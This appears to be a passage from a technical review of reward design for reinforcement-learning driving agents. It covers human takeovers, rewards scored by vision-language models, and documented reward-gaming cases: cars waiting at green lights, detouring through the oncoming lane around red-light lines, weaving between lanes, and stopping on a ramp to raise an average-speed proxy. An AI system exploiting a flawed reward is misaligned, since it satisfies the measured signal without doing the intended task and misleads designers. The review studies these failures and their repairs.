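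A better argument is that the penalty is safe if none of the best policies would ever cause a takeover, just as an extra penalty for running red lights is safe if the best policies never run them. This argument holds even if the human misses some dangerous states. The agent then misses a useful warning, but it still loses 10 points under R if it crashes.

False alarms are the greater threat because they can change which policy is best. Suppose the best policy turns into a small but safe gap, and a nervous trainer grabs the controls every time. The agent loses 10 points each time, as many as it earns for completing the turn, and may learn to wait for a gap that suits the trainer. That may be the right choice for a nervous passenger.

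Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rarely holds. A person's judgement varies with fatigue and mood, different people disagree, and nobody can reliably sort camera-like images into acceptable and unacceptable states. A potential has to give each state one score, so it can't fit a trainer who intervenes in a state on Monday but not in the same state on Tuesday.

### Results in two traffic scenes

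The experiments took place in CARLA. In one scene, the agent controlled the pedals while turning left from a side road, without traffic lights, into traffic that would not give way. In the other, it steered through dense motorway traffic while another program controlled its speed. Both rewards gave 10 for finishing and −10 for a collision.

The left-turn reward also subtracted the difference between the car's speed and 5 metres per second at every step. Under the formula as written, a car that stands still loses 5 points every tenth of a second, so it loses as many points in two steps as it would for a collision or a takeover. Crashing immediately therefore earns more than waiting forever. The human demonstrations may have been very important here, since they showed the agent how to get through the junction without crashing or waiting forever.

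In the runs that Wu and colleagues compared, a network that had learned to imitate a person in a driving simulator replaced live trainers, under fixed conditions. This made the comparison fair but removed the fatigue and disagreement that can make the method less effective with real people.

The full algorithm, PHIL, combines the penalty, the imitation term and a rule that replays human actions more often when they look better than the agent's own. Wu and colleagues compared it with two other methods that learn from takeovers, and tested each trained agent on 50 drives per scene. The table shows the average distance in metres before the drive ended.

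| Driver | Left turn (about 21 m) | Congestion (about 80 m) | Congestion, altered traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHIL | 21.28 | 80.15 | 77.29 |
| IA-TD3: penalty and imitation | 20.37 | 79.26 | 78.39 |
| HI-TD3: penalty, no imitation | 20.87 | 76.27 | 73.57 |
| The network imitating a person | 20.70 | 80.11 | 75.15 |

PHIL learned much faster than the other methods. It matched their best final results in under 50 episodes on the left turn and in 220 on the motorway, which Wu and colleagues count as efficiency gains of over 700% and 120%. These gains are weak evidence for the penalty's value, because both of the other methods used one too. When Wu and colleagues removed PHIL's components one at a time, they found that the penalty helped, but the replay rule mattered most for final performance.

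They also replaced a third of the human model's actions with random ones, and PHIL's performance barely changed. The takeovers still began at the right moments, so this experiment tests the effect of bad driving after a takeover, but not of missed or unnecessary takeovers.

### Ending the drive at a takeover

A simpler design ends the drive when the person takes over. Kendall and colleagues did this with a real car in *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018). The reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took control, and the car learned to follow a lane from a single camera in a few training drives.

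This design needs no penalty because a takeover ends the drive and the agent loses the rewards still to come, as with Roach's crashes. At 5 metres per second, ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, those rewards are worth about 50 metres. The takeover is also part of the true reward here, so no shaping term can conflict with it. However, this makes the safety driver's habits part of the task, so a car trained with a cautious safety driver learns to drive cautiously.

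With the left-turn reward above, the same rule would create a termination bias, because a waiting car could stop accumulating negative reward by frightening the safety driver into taking over.

### Learning from the seconds around a takeover

Recent work uses takeovers to improve driving models already trained by imitation. Some methods turn each takeover into a preference for the expert's driving over the model's, and train on these preferences. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that these methods leave out the moments before the takeover, when the model could still have avoided the danger.

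Gao and colleagues' system, TakeVLA, starts from a model that takes in camera images, describes in words what the car should do, and then plans a path. An expert takes over if the model goes half a second without slowing when it should, if a collision is less than a second away, or if the car is stuck in traffic. The expert then drives for 2.5 seconds. The model has no expert driving to copy for the second before the takeover, so Gao and colleagues give it corrected words, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision.

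The model then practises in a reconstruction of the scene. It proposes eight responses, each simulated for two seconds. The reward subtracts the car's distance from the expert's path at every step, and a further 30 whenever the car overlaps another road user. The distance penalty only guides the model toward safe driving, since another path might be just as safe.

Gao and colleagues added these parts one at a time in the first of three training rounds. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction.

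| Training | Driving score | Average time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.79 | 7.23 s |
| + expert driving after takeovers | 86.22 | 7.56 s |
| + more urgent wording | 86.73 | 7.53 s |
| + the second before the takeover | 87.25 | 7.99 s |
| + practice with the reward | 87.79 | 8.16 s |

About half the gain in driving score came from copying the expert, and the reward added about half a point. The last second before the takeover contributed most to the safety margin. After three rounds, the driving score reached 89.72, and the share of routes completed on time without a violation rose from 65% to 74%.

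The expert in these tests was a rule-based program with access to the simulator's exact data. It never got tired, and it always took over under the same conditions. A human safety driver would intervene less predictably, so the second before a takeover might contain nothing that needed correcting.

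## Rewards written or scored by language and vision models

Most people can describe good driving more easily than they can write a formula for it. Designers can give such a description to a language model, which writes the reward as program code for the simulator to run. They can also have a vision-language model compare an image of the scene with a sentence such as "the road is clear with no car accidents", and use the resulting score as part of the reward.

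### Reward code from a language model

The best-known system of the first kind is Eureka, from 2023. As Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, a language model reads the task description and proposes several reward functions. Eureka trains an agent on each one, keeps the best and shows the language model how each term of the reward behaved during training. The language model then writes improved versions, and the cycle repeats. According to *R²E* (2026), earlier systems relied heavily on task-specific templates, worked examples and human feedback.

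Eureka needs a numerical measure of success to pick the best agent, and driving has no agreed measure. A number also may not show how an agent succeeded. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, a simulated humanoid was supposed to push a package gently to a target, but the agent trained on Eureka's reward threw it there. In their own system, a vision-language model watches videos of each agent and explains what went wrong before the reward code is revised. On humanoid tasks, the system's agents succeeded about as often as Eureka's and, according to another vision-language model, followed the instructions more closely.

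*REvolve* (2024) uses a similar loop for driving but replaces the success measure with human feedback. *DriveMind* warns that this kind of search can produce invalid or overfitted code, and that a fully automatic version may reinforce its own biases.

Ma and colleagues also used no success measure for their racing agents. They asked for agents that "win races while obeying standard motorsport rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions, a filter kept five, and the researchers trained an agent on each of the five. A vision-language model compared the agents in pairs to pick the best, and one of the researchers commented on its driving. The comments and the reward code went into the next prompt.

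| Version | Agents within the limits for collisions and leaving the track | Agents that placed better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward function per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full search, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Most of the system's reliability came from the human comments. Without them, only three agents stayed within the limits. Searching over several reward functions made a smaller difference. The vision-language model agreed with human experts 74% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (79%). The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 comparisons to work well and the system collected only ten per round.

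The generated functions also differed mainly in their weights. When Ma and colleagues retuned the weights, the other functions matched the best one almost perfectly. The language model had set the original weights when it wrote the code, so automating the code did not solve the old problem of weighting the terms.

### CLIP-RLDrive: a bonus for the recommended action

Many systems of the second kind use CLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors (lists of numbers). Its training makes the vector of an image point in roughly the same direction as the vector of a matching caption. The score is the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1:

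sim(image, text) = (image vector · text vector) ÷ (product of their lengths)

In CLIP-RLDrive, Doroudian and Taghavifar used this score to train a car to turn left at a simulated intersection without traffic lights. Once a second, the agent chooses to speed up, slow down or hold its speed. The researchers collected 500 images of the intersection, labelled each with a one-sentence instruction and retrained CLIP's last layer on these pairs. During training, CLIP compares the current image with a text for each of the three actions, and the best match becomes the recommended action. The agent then receives

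R + 1.2 × sim(image, text) if it took the recommended action, and R otherwise

The basic reward R gives 1 for an efficient speed, 2 for arriving and −5 for a collision.

Doroudian and Taghavifar trained DQN and PPO agents for 8,000 steps each, with and without the CLIP bonus, then tested each agent on 100 drives.

| Agent | Success, 1 other vehicle | Collision | Time-out | Success, 6 other vehicles |
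|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, R only | 70% | 30% | 0% | 50% |
| DQN with CLIP | 96% | 4% | 0% | 72% |
| PPO, R only | 78% | 22% | 0% | 56% |
| PPO with CLIP | 38% | 8% | 54% | 26% |

This tests the score directly, because R stays the same within each pair. With one other vehicle, the bonus raised DQN's success rate by 26 percentage points and lowered PPO's by 40.

The bonus may partly explain the time-outs, because a car can keep collecting it without arriving, as with the lane reward that made a car circle the block. A drive lasts up to 30 seconds, so a waiting car can collect the bonus 30 times. Even at a similarity of 0.3, that adds up to 10.8, compared with a single reward of 2 for arriving. However, the PPO agent often ignored the recommendation to slow down, so it wasn't simply collecting the bonus by waiting. Doroudian and Taghavifar blame its jerky driving. PPO may also have needed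 more than 8,000 steps, and the two algorithms used different discount factors, so the experiment doesn't show why the bonus helped only one of them.

### VLM-RL: two prompts set a target speed

*VLM-RL* (2024) uses CLIP without retraining it and compares each image with two fixed prompts. The positive prompt is "the road is clear with no car accidents", and the negative one is "two cars have collided with each other on the road". The score is

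0.5 × sim(image, positive) − 0.5 × sim(image, negative)

The software cuts off scores outside the range from −0.03 to 0 and stretches that range to run from 0 to 1. Multiplying the result by the maximum speed gives a target speed, so the car should drive fast when the scene looks safe and stop when it looks like a crash. The added reward is a product of four factors, each between 0 and 1:

speed factor × lane position × heading × stability

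The speed factor is 1 at the target speed and falls as the car's speed moves away from it. Engineers wrote the other three factors by hand. Because the factors are multiplied, a car far from the lane centre can't make up for it by driving at the right speed. The agent's total reward is this product times a weight, plus a sparse task reward.

In CARLA, with 20 other vehicles, *VLM-RL* succeeded on 93% of test drives. Reward code from *REvolve* reached 83%, and the better of two agents trained on ChatScene, a hand-written reward, reached 73%. Four methods that used only a CLIP score had a 0% success rate because their cars hardly moved. One of these, LORD, rose to 67% when the researchers added a reward for speed, which got the car moving. There was no run with the speed reward alone, so it is unclear how much LORD's CLIP score contributed.

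Removing one of the two prompts lowered the success rate of *VLM-RL* to 75% or 77%, depending on which was removed. Changing only how the agent's top-down map was drawn lowered it about as much, to 78%.

### DriveVLM-RL: a larger model for pedestrians and cyclists

The same group extended the method to busier traffic. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, added 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles to the 20 vehicles. They kept the two-prompt CLIP score, which they compute on a top-down image, and added a second score for the front camera:

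1. A small, fast detector looks for people, bicycles, motorcycles and eight kinds of animal, including elephants and giraffes.
2. If it finds any, the software sends recent camera frames to Qwen3-VL, a larger vision-language model. This model describes the danger in a sentence, such as "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead", and can draw on ten example descriptions.
3. CLIP compares the camera image with that sentence, which takes the place of the negative prompt. If the detector finds nothing, the second score is 0.

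The software adds the two scores, limits the sum to between −0.1 and 0.2, and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. As before, the result sets the target speed, so a sum of 0.05 gives a target of half the maximum speed. The agent's reward is the same kind of four-factor product, or a large penalty when it crashes.

The formula has no separate reward for reaching the destination. Apart from the crash penalty, the product is the whole reward, although Huang and colleagues call it a shaping reward.

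Qwen3-VL is too slow to call at every step, so the car keeps driving while a separate process fills in the rewards for stored steps, at about one step per second. In four sample drives, the detector would have triggered the larger model on between 11% and 66% of frames. Once trained, the agent drives without any of these models.

Huang and colleagues compared the system with 11 others, all retrained in the new traffic. They tested each on ten routes after each of three training runs. The last three rows show versions of DriveVLM-RL with one part changed, each trained only once.

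| Agent | Success | Collisions per drive | Speed at collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 0.20 | 1.75 km/h |
| Chen-SAC, hand-written reward | 50% | 0.50 | 16.04 km/h |
| ChatScene-PPO, hand-written reward | 40% | 0.60 | 6.05 km/h |
| *REvolve*, language-model code | 40% | 0.60 | 10.33 km/h |
| *VLM-RL* | 40% | 0.10 | 10.09 km/h |
| Top-down image for both scores | 43% | 0.31 | 3.87 km/h |
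| Larger model called on every frame | 30% | 0.50 | 7.38 km/h |
| Model scores only, no driving factors | 40% | 0.10 | 9.46 km/h |

DriveVLM-RL's lead over the best hand-written reward is small, since the success rates of 57% and 50% correspond to about 17 and 15 successful drives out of 30. In four unfamiliar towns the order reversed, with average success rates of 5.8% for DriveVLM-RL and 14.3% for ChatScene-PPO. DriveVLM-RL still had the slowest collisions in every town, averaging about 5 km/h compared with 11 km/h for the other two systems tested there. There is therefore stronger evidence that it has slower collisions than that it succeeds on more drives.

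### How much the model's score explains

Comparing DriveVLM-RL with *VLM-RL* roughly shows what the larger model adds, because both systems multiply a speed factor by similar hand-written factors. DriveVLM-RL's success rate was 17 percentage points higher and its collisions happened at much lower speeds, though it had more of them.

The hand-written factors could account for much of DriveVLM-RL's success, because no experiment shows what the model scores add to them. Such an experiment would keep the lane, heading and stability factors but fix the target speed or set it by a simple rule about obstacles. Toromanoff and colleagues ran such a test on their own reward by fixing the desired speed at 40 km/h.

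The opposite test, using only the model scores, still reached 40%. Huang and colleagues call this behaviour "defensive stagnation" and say the agent could earn a high score by remaining nearly stationary. But this agent averaged 14.0 km/h, close to the full system's 14.5 km/h, so the description doesn't fit the test results well.

Another experiment removed the collision penalty and let the drive continue after the agent hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, so the agent had to learn to avoid them from the rest of the reward. Near the end of training, 27% of DriveVLM-RL's drives included such a collision, compared with 34% for *VLM-RL* and 33% for ChatScene-PPO. The larger model may have reduced these collisions slightly, but not enough to make up for the missing penalty.

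### Noise, missing speed and forgotten requirements

CLIP scores vary over a narrow range, so small errors matter. In *VLM-RL*, a change of 0.01 in the score moves the target speed by a third of the maximum. The score also depends on the size of the CLIP model. During a side collision, the smallest version's score stayed nearly flat at around −0.02, while the largest version's fell to −0.14. However, agents trained with larger versions did not always drive better, and those trained with the second-largest averaged only about 2 km/h.

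Scoring more frames can also make the reward noisier. When Huang and colleagues called the larger model on every frame, the success rate fell to 30%. They report that the model flagged imaginary dangers on clear roads, such as a vehicle that might suddenly appear, and that the extra computation delayed the rewards.

A single image doesn't show how fast the car is moving. Identical views of a clear road get the same CLIP score at 20 km/h and at 80 km/h, so *VLM-RL* needs a separate speed factor. Video helps, but models still judge motion and distance poorly. In the racing study, the vision-language model agreed with human experts 63% of the time when it was given only video, and 71% when it was given only the recorded driving data. *DriveReward* (2026) trained a vision-language model specifically to judge planned driving paths, and the model's judgements improved significantly with explicit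 training on spatial geometry.

Prompts, like hand-written formulas, can also leave out a requirement. Neither prompt in *VLM-RL* mentions the edge of the road, and the score barely changed when a car drove off the road, so the hand-written lane factor had to account for this. The negative prompt mentions only cars, which may explain why *VLM-RL* hit the most pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists when collisions with them carried no penalty.

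### Image comparisons as a potential

An unreliable score does less damage as a potential, because a potential-based reward cannot change which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, apply this idea to simulated robot arms. They show a small vision-language model two images from the agent's past experience and ask which is closer to the goal. A network then learns a score r(s) for each image s from these answers. It assumes that the model prefers image i to image j with probability

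exp(r(i)) ÷ (exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j)))

The potential is 0.9 × σ(r(s)), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The potential is set to zero in states that end the task. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, which is higher than the potential can be, so an agent that reaches the goal gains more than the potential it loses. When the network improves, the software recalculates the stored shaping rewards.

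The model's answers were poor. They were right 48% to 75% of the time, depending on the task, while always choosing the same image would score 49.5%. One of the two models chose the second image in at least 80% of its answers on every task. The agents still learned faster than with the sparse reward alone, though only slightly faster on the two tasks where the answers were no better than chance. When Müller and Kudenko instead used an earlier method, RL-VLM-F, to add the learned score directly to the sparse reward, the score interfered with learning on three of the five main tasks.

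They also replaced the model with a program that gave the wrong answer every time. Agents still learned to open a door, as the theory allows, but the wrong answers slowed their learning early in training.

For a car, this method would stop a faulty score from making it worthwhile to wait forever or leave the road, provided that the true reward doesn't itself favor those choices. But the potential might give less guidance than it does for a robot arm. An image of a half-open door shows how much of the task remains, but an image of a clear road doesn't show how far the car is from its destination.

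## Driving agents that collect the reward without driving well

The car that circles the block was a calculated example, but researchers have also observed trained driving agents earning reward in ways nobody intended. This is usually called reward hacking, though Knox and colleagues prefer the term "loopholes" because "hacking" unfairly blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward.

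An agent may drive badly because its reward has a loophole or because it hasn't learned enough. To tell which, Knox and colleagues suggest estimating the return of the bad drive and of the same drive with only the bad behaviour removed. If the bad drive earns more, the reward probably has a loophole.

### Waiting at green lights

Roach's reward includes a speed term that is highest when the car matches a desired speed. *CaRL* retrained Roach and found that it sometimes learned to wait at green lights.

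At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward of 1 on every step. When the light turns green, the desired speed rises to 6 metres per second and a stationary car earns 1 − 6/6 = 0. But CARLA's lights often stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that doesn't move during the green soon earns 1 per step again.

Waiting can't earn more than perfect driving, because a car moving at 6 metres per second also earns 1 per step, but it can earn more than a beginner's driving. The table gives discounted returns from the moment the light turns green, using Roach's discount factor, time step and crash penalty. It assumes that the light is red for 30 seconds and green for 10, and that the moving cars meet no more red lights. It leaves out the smaller terms for position, heading and steering.

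| Behaviour | Discounted return |
|---|---|
| Stays at the light through every green | 35 |
| Drives at 4 m/s, crashes every 10 seconds on average | 31 |
| Drives at 4 m/s, crashes every 100 seconds on average | 60 |
| Drives at 6 m/s and never crashes | 100 |

Zhang and colleagues end a drive after 90 seconds of standing still, but this lowers the return from waiting by only about 0.01. Those 90 seconds are 900 steps, and a reward that far ahead counts for about a ten-thousandth of its value.

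*CaRL* describes an agent with about 2 million steps of experience that stood still at a green light. In many training runs, the agent later stopped doing this, as expected from the table if an agent learns to crash less. But a fully trained agent still slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 after passing it. The designers presume that slowing down improved its chances of catching the next red light.

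The reward makes this behaviour plausible, because at 4 metres per second the car earns only 0.67 per step, less than it would earn standing at a red light. If the light in the example has two seconds of green left, stopping for the next red is worth at least 79, compared with 60 for driving on with an occasional crash. Ordinary caution could also explain the slowing, because cars cross paths at junctions. *CaRL* illustrates the behaviour with individual drives and does not count the runs that showed it.

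To fix this, the designers replaced the reward with one based on the share of the route completed. A drive can earn at most 100 points for progress, and a standing car earns none, whatever the colour of the light. Removing only the reward for standing at red lights might have been riskier. The agent that Toromanoff and colleagues trained without either that reward or the hint to brake ran most red lights.

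### Driving around a red light

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained agents that they eventually want to use on a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They used self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars and learn by driving among each other, without imitating human driving. Each training drive put 32 vehicles in a small area of the city's map and lasted 20 to 40 seconds. They trained two small networks with PPO. The one they examined most closely, a Transformer, collected 57 years of driving experience in 8 to 10 days.

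These were the main parts of the reward, where v is the car's speed in metres per second:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint, about every 5 seconds at the speed limit | 0.25 |
| Hitting another vehicle or the edge of the road | Up to −(1 + 0.1v) |
| Crossing a stop line while the light is red | Up to −1 |
| Driving against the direction of the lane | Up to about −0.025 per step |
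| Accelerating, braking or cornering too hard | Up to −0.01 per step |
| Crossing the line at a stop or yield sign | None |

Smaller terms rewarded the car for moving and for staying near the lane centre. Sisask and colleagues drew most of the reward weights at random for each car and gave them to the network as inputs, so that the traffic included both careful and reckless drivers. In the tests, they set every weight to its maximum.

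The researchers tested the agents in CARLA, on maps the agents had never seen, and watched recordings of 110 red-light violations by the Transformer. About 16% of these, or roughly 18, were reward hacks. In the training simulator, a traffic light's stop line covers only the lane that enters the junction. The car moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the line and entered the junction without a penalty.

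The reward terms roughly explain why going around the line could earn a car more reward. A five-second wait delays the car by about one waypoint, which reduces its reward by at most 0.25. Driving straight over the line carries a penalty of up to 1, so a car with a high red-light weight does better by waiting. Going around the line avoids that penalty, and the car loses only what the other terms subtract. For half of the training cars, the penalty for driving against the lane was at most a tenth of its maximum, so they lost 0.05 or less for two seconds in the oncoming lane. If the road was clear, these cars earned more by going around the light than by waiting.

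At the maximum weights, the same two seconds would bring a penalty of about 0.5 if the simulator compares the car's direction with that of the oncoming lane. A short wait would then be the better choice, even in the tests where the hack appeared. The network may have carried over behavior learned from cars that received only a small penalty for the detour.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacks into those that exploit a flawed reward and those that exploit a gap in the environment, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy. The Tartu case could be either. A designer could change the environment by extending the stop line across the oncoming lane, but then cars leaving the junction would also cross a red line, unless the code checked their direction. Sisask and colleagues instead propose adding a penalty to the reward for driving through the junction while the light is red, but they have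 not yet tested this.

The short line also can't be the whole explanation. Gigaflow, the earlier self-play system that the study follows, ran very few red lights, even though Sisask and colleagues believe it modelled and penalised them in much the same way. Gigaflow's network was about ten times as large and had trained on CARLA's own maps, but the study does not show whether either difference matters here.

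### Violations that were not hacks

Most of the recorded violations had other causes. Sisask and colleagues also watched 117 stop-sign violations and sorted them by what the car did.

| Violation | Share | What happened | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 84% | The light turned red after the car had crossed the line | Training and benchmark rules differ |
| Red light | 16% | The car went around the line | Reward hack |
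| Stop sign | 62% | The car did not need to yield to anyone | No reward for stopping |
| Stop sign | 24% | The car stopped to yield, but before or after the sign | No reward for stopping at the sign |
| Stop sign | 14% | The car did not stop and created danger | No reward for stopping, and poor yielding |

In the first row, the car followed the red-light rule it had trained on. The training simulator penalises a car that touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also records a violation if the car has crossed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light changes. The agent gained nothing from breaking CARLA's rule, because its training reward did not include it. A designer who wants a better benchmark score can train with CARLA's definition, but closing the gap in the oncoming lane would not affect these violations.

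The missing reward at stop signs was deliberate. The Tartu map marks stop and yield signs with the same kind of line, and yield signs are much more common in the city. Sisask and colleagues didn't want the car to stop at every yield sign, so they treated all the lines as yield lines and gave no reward or penalty for crossing them. A car that drives past an empty stop sign is therefore doing what the reward allows, not exploiting it, and more training on this reward won't teach it to stop there.

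The agents learned to yield in some situations because the reward penalised collisions. In 63 test scenes, one car approached on a main road and another from a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the agents, the outcome changed in only one scene. The agents had apparently learned to avoid each other without using the lines to decide who goes first.

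This works when every car runs the same policy, but it may fail with other drivers. Sisask and colleagues say the agents rely too heavily on cooperation, which could explain some of the dangerous stop-sign violations. A missing reward term alone does not explain them, since the reward did penalise crashes.

The car behaved similarly with pedestrians at crosswalks. The reward included no term for letting them cross. The car stopped for 39% of those waiting at the side of the road. When a pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14% of the scenes, passed behind them in 71% and drove in front of them in 15%.

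Adding the missing term can be hard. The researchers have not found a general way to compute whether a car yielded at a line. They suggest combining self-play with data from human drivers. For crosswalks, they suggest a penalty for passing people who are waiting to cross.

### Endless lane changes

In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) tried several rewards while training a car in a simple highway simulator. The car could change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing.

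One driving agent at first earned a reward for every second it moved forward. It learned to avoid collisions but drove too cautiously. This reward favours caution because a slow car earns as much per second as a fast one and is less likely to crash.

Next they gave a large reward for speed. The agent accelerated all the time and soon crashed, so they reduced the reward. In the final version, the car gets 0.5 per step when it accelerates or drives at top speed, and loses 1 for a collision. Two steps of acceleration still offset the penalty for a collision. As with Roach, the main deterrent is that a crash ends the drive.

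The car now learned to change lanes to survive longer. But when the neighbouring lanes were empty, it kept moving back and forth between two or three of them. At top speed, the car earns 0.5 per step whether or not it changes lanes. The reward for surviving encourages the agent to avoid slower traffic, but nothing in the formula favours driving straight once the road is clear. Strictly, this isn't a hack by Knox and colleagues' test, because removing the lane changes would leave the return the same.

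Srinivasan and colleagues added 0.3 per step for driving in the rightmost lane, which they define as the fast lane. This breaks the tie:

| Driving at top speed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in the right lane | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Alternating between the right lane and the next | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Staying in another lane | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The car can still gain by overtaking, because it earns 0.3 per step when stuck behind slow traffic in the right lane and 0.5 when driving fast in another lane. After some tuning, the researchers judged its behaviour reasonable, but they did not report how often it changed lanes before or after the fix.

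However, the repair doesn't remove the tie between the other lanes. A small penalty for each lane change would, but Knox and colleagues point out that such penalties can discourage a car from moving away from someone who is behaving unpredictably.

### A rally car that stayed in the middle

Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to drive in a realistic rally game. A rally's real score is available only at the end of the track, so they needed a reward for every frame. An earlier racing agent had used speed and direction, roughly

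R = v cos α

where v is the speed and α is the angle between the car and the road. With this reward, the car slid along the guard rail. The rail runs parallel to the road, so a car scraping along it has an angle of zero and receives the full reward for its speed.

Jaritz and colleagues therefore subtracted d, the distance from the middle of the road:

R = v(cos α − d)

In tests on a single track, the new reward reduced collisions from 9.2 to 2.3 per kilometre and the car's average speed from 106.3 to 91.4 km/h. The agent also learned faster with it.

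But the car no longer took bends on the inside, as a good racing driver would. For a car pointing along the road, the reward is v(1 − d), where v is its speed and d is its distance from the middle of the road. At d = 0.5 the car has to drive twice as fast to earn the same reward as in the middle, and at d = 1 it earns nothing at any speed. Cutting a corner rarely doubles a car's speed, so the reward favours the middle even when another line would be quicker. Jaritz and colleagues also blame the network's lack of anticipation. Knox and colleagues count the case as a learned loophole.

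Two other versions of the reward gave the car more room on the road. One subtracted distance only once the car had left the road, and the other increased the penalty smoothly near the edge. Both also substantially reduced the number of hits. The first did worst of the three distance rewards, probably because it gives the agent no information about its position while the car is still on the road.

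City driving has a version of this problem. Roach has to keep close to a lane chosen by a route planner, which puts lane changes at fixed places regardless of traffic. If another car is in the way, Roach has to stop and wait, even on a highway. According to *CaRL*, it often crashes because it fails to stop.

The reward was only partly responsible. The agent kept following the planner's lane even after the designers changed the reward to allow other lanes, probably because the planned route was also drawn on the map it received as input. The agent began to choose its own lanes only when the designers drew the route solely inside junctions. It then had fewer of these collisions but sometimes took the wrong turn.

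An incentive for speed can also outweigh other goals. *V-Max* (2025), a framework for training driving agents, compares a simple safety reward with versions that add further terms. Adding a navigation goal improved progress while keeping the car safe. Adding incentives for speed and comfort produced the most progress, but also more collisions and more driving off the road. This version also had the lowest comfort score, even though it explicitly rewarded comfort. *V-Max* suggests that comfort was hard to learn and that the stronger incentive for speed outweighed it.

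### Four causes and their repairs

These cases have four main causes, and a repair that works for one may do nothing for another.

| Cause | Cases | What the repair has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable income | Waiting at green lights | Limit the total, or reward only new progress |
| A penalty with a gap in its coverage | Passing a red light in the oncoming lane | Penalise the outcome wherever the car drives |
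| A hint that overrides the outcome | Staying in the middle of the track; speed at the expense of safety and comfort | Weaken, reshape or remove the hint |
| A missing term | Ignoring stop signs; endless lane changes; sliding along the guard rail | Add the term, if anyone can measure it |

Raising the weight of a reward term helps with only some of these problems. A larger red-light penalty gives the car more reason to take the detour through the oncoming lane instead of crossing the line, and raising weights can't help when the reward lacks the needed term. Limiting the total reward would stop a car from collecting it forever at a traffic light, but would not make a rally car cut corners.

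Making the speed and lane-centre shaping rewards potential-based would stop them from overriding the outcome, but it would not fix gaps in the true reward or add a missing rule.

Fixing one fault in a reward can introduce another. Jaritz and colleagues stopped the car from scraping along the rail by adding the distance term, but that term then kept the car in the middle of the track. Similarly, the right-lane reward supplied a missing lane preference, but that preference can be wrong in some traffic.

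### Evidence from real roads

All of these failures happened in simulators or a video game. Jaritz and colleagues also showed their agent videos of real roads, and it often chose sensible controls. But nobody applied those controls to a car, so the test could not show whether the agent would keep to the middle of a real road. *CaRL* leaves transfer to real cars for future work. Sisask and colleagues consider their agents' collision and off-road rates still too high for real traffic. Their agents also trained with perfect knowledge of surrounding vehicles, which a real car's sensors cannot provide.

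Controllers trained with shaped rewards have nevertheless been tested on real roads. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) describe controllers for a highway test with 100 automated vehicles, which as of 2023 was the largest field test of vehicles designed to smooth traffic flow. They discuss reward shaping as part of the path from simulation to the highway, and they report benefits for traffic flow. This is evidence that a controller trained with a shaped reward can work outside a simulator. The test provides little evidence about the failures above, because smoothing highway traffic is a much narrower task than driving through a city with traffic lights, stop signs and pedestrians.

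Published cases also don't reliably show how often loopholes occur. In their 2021 review, Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in research on driving. They suggest this may be because designers adjust their rewards by trial and error, and would notice and remove such a loophole before publishing. Less obvious loopholes, such as one that leads a car to drive slightly too slowly towards a green light, are easier to miss.

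## Why stronger training can make a flawed reward worse

Designers often find a loophole by watching a trained agent, but an agent with a small network or little training may miss a loophole that a stronger agent would find. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by training agents of different strengths on the same flawed proxy rewards, which stand in for the true reward and are easier to measure or optimise. They trained each agent only on the proxy, then scored it on the true reward.

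### A car that never merges

In one simulation, cars join a motorway from a ramp. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can but slow down when close to the car in front. The agent controls the acceleration of a few automated cars. It observes the position and speed of each automated car and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The true reward is higher for short commutes and gentle acceleration. The proxy reward replaces commute time with the average speed of all the cars.

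Agents with small networks merged the automated car onto the motorway, which slowed traffic slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Stopping the car raised the average speed because the motorway cars no longer had to make room for it, but its passengers never reached their destination.

A small example shows why the average rises. *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (2021) uses a similar merge, with 2,000 cars an hour arriving on the motorway and 200 on the ramp. Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and 2 on the ramp, in the same ratio, and the motorway cars travel 700 metres and the ramp cars 300. The speeds are made up.

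| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp cars stop |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 motorway cars | 20 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the 2 ramp cars | 15 m/s | 0 |
| Average speed | 19.5 m/s | 22.7 m/s |
| Average journey time | 33.6 s | 52.7 s after five minutes, and rising |

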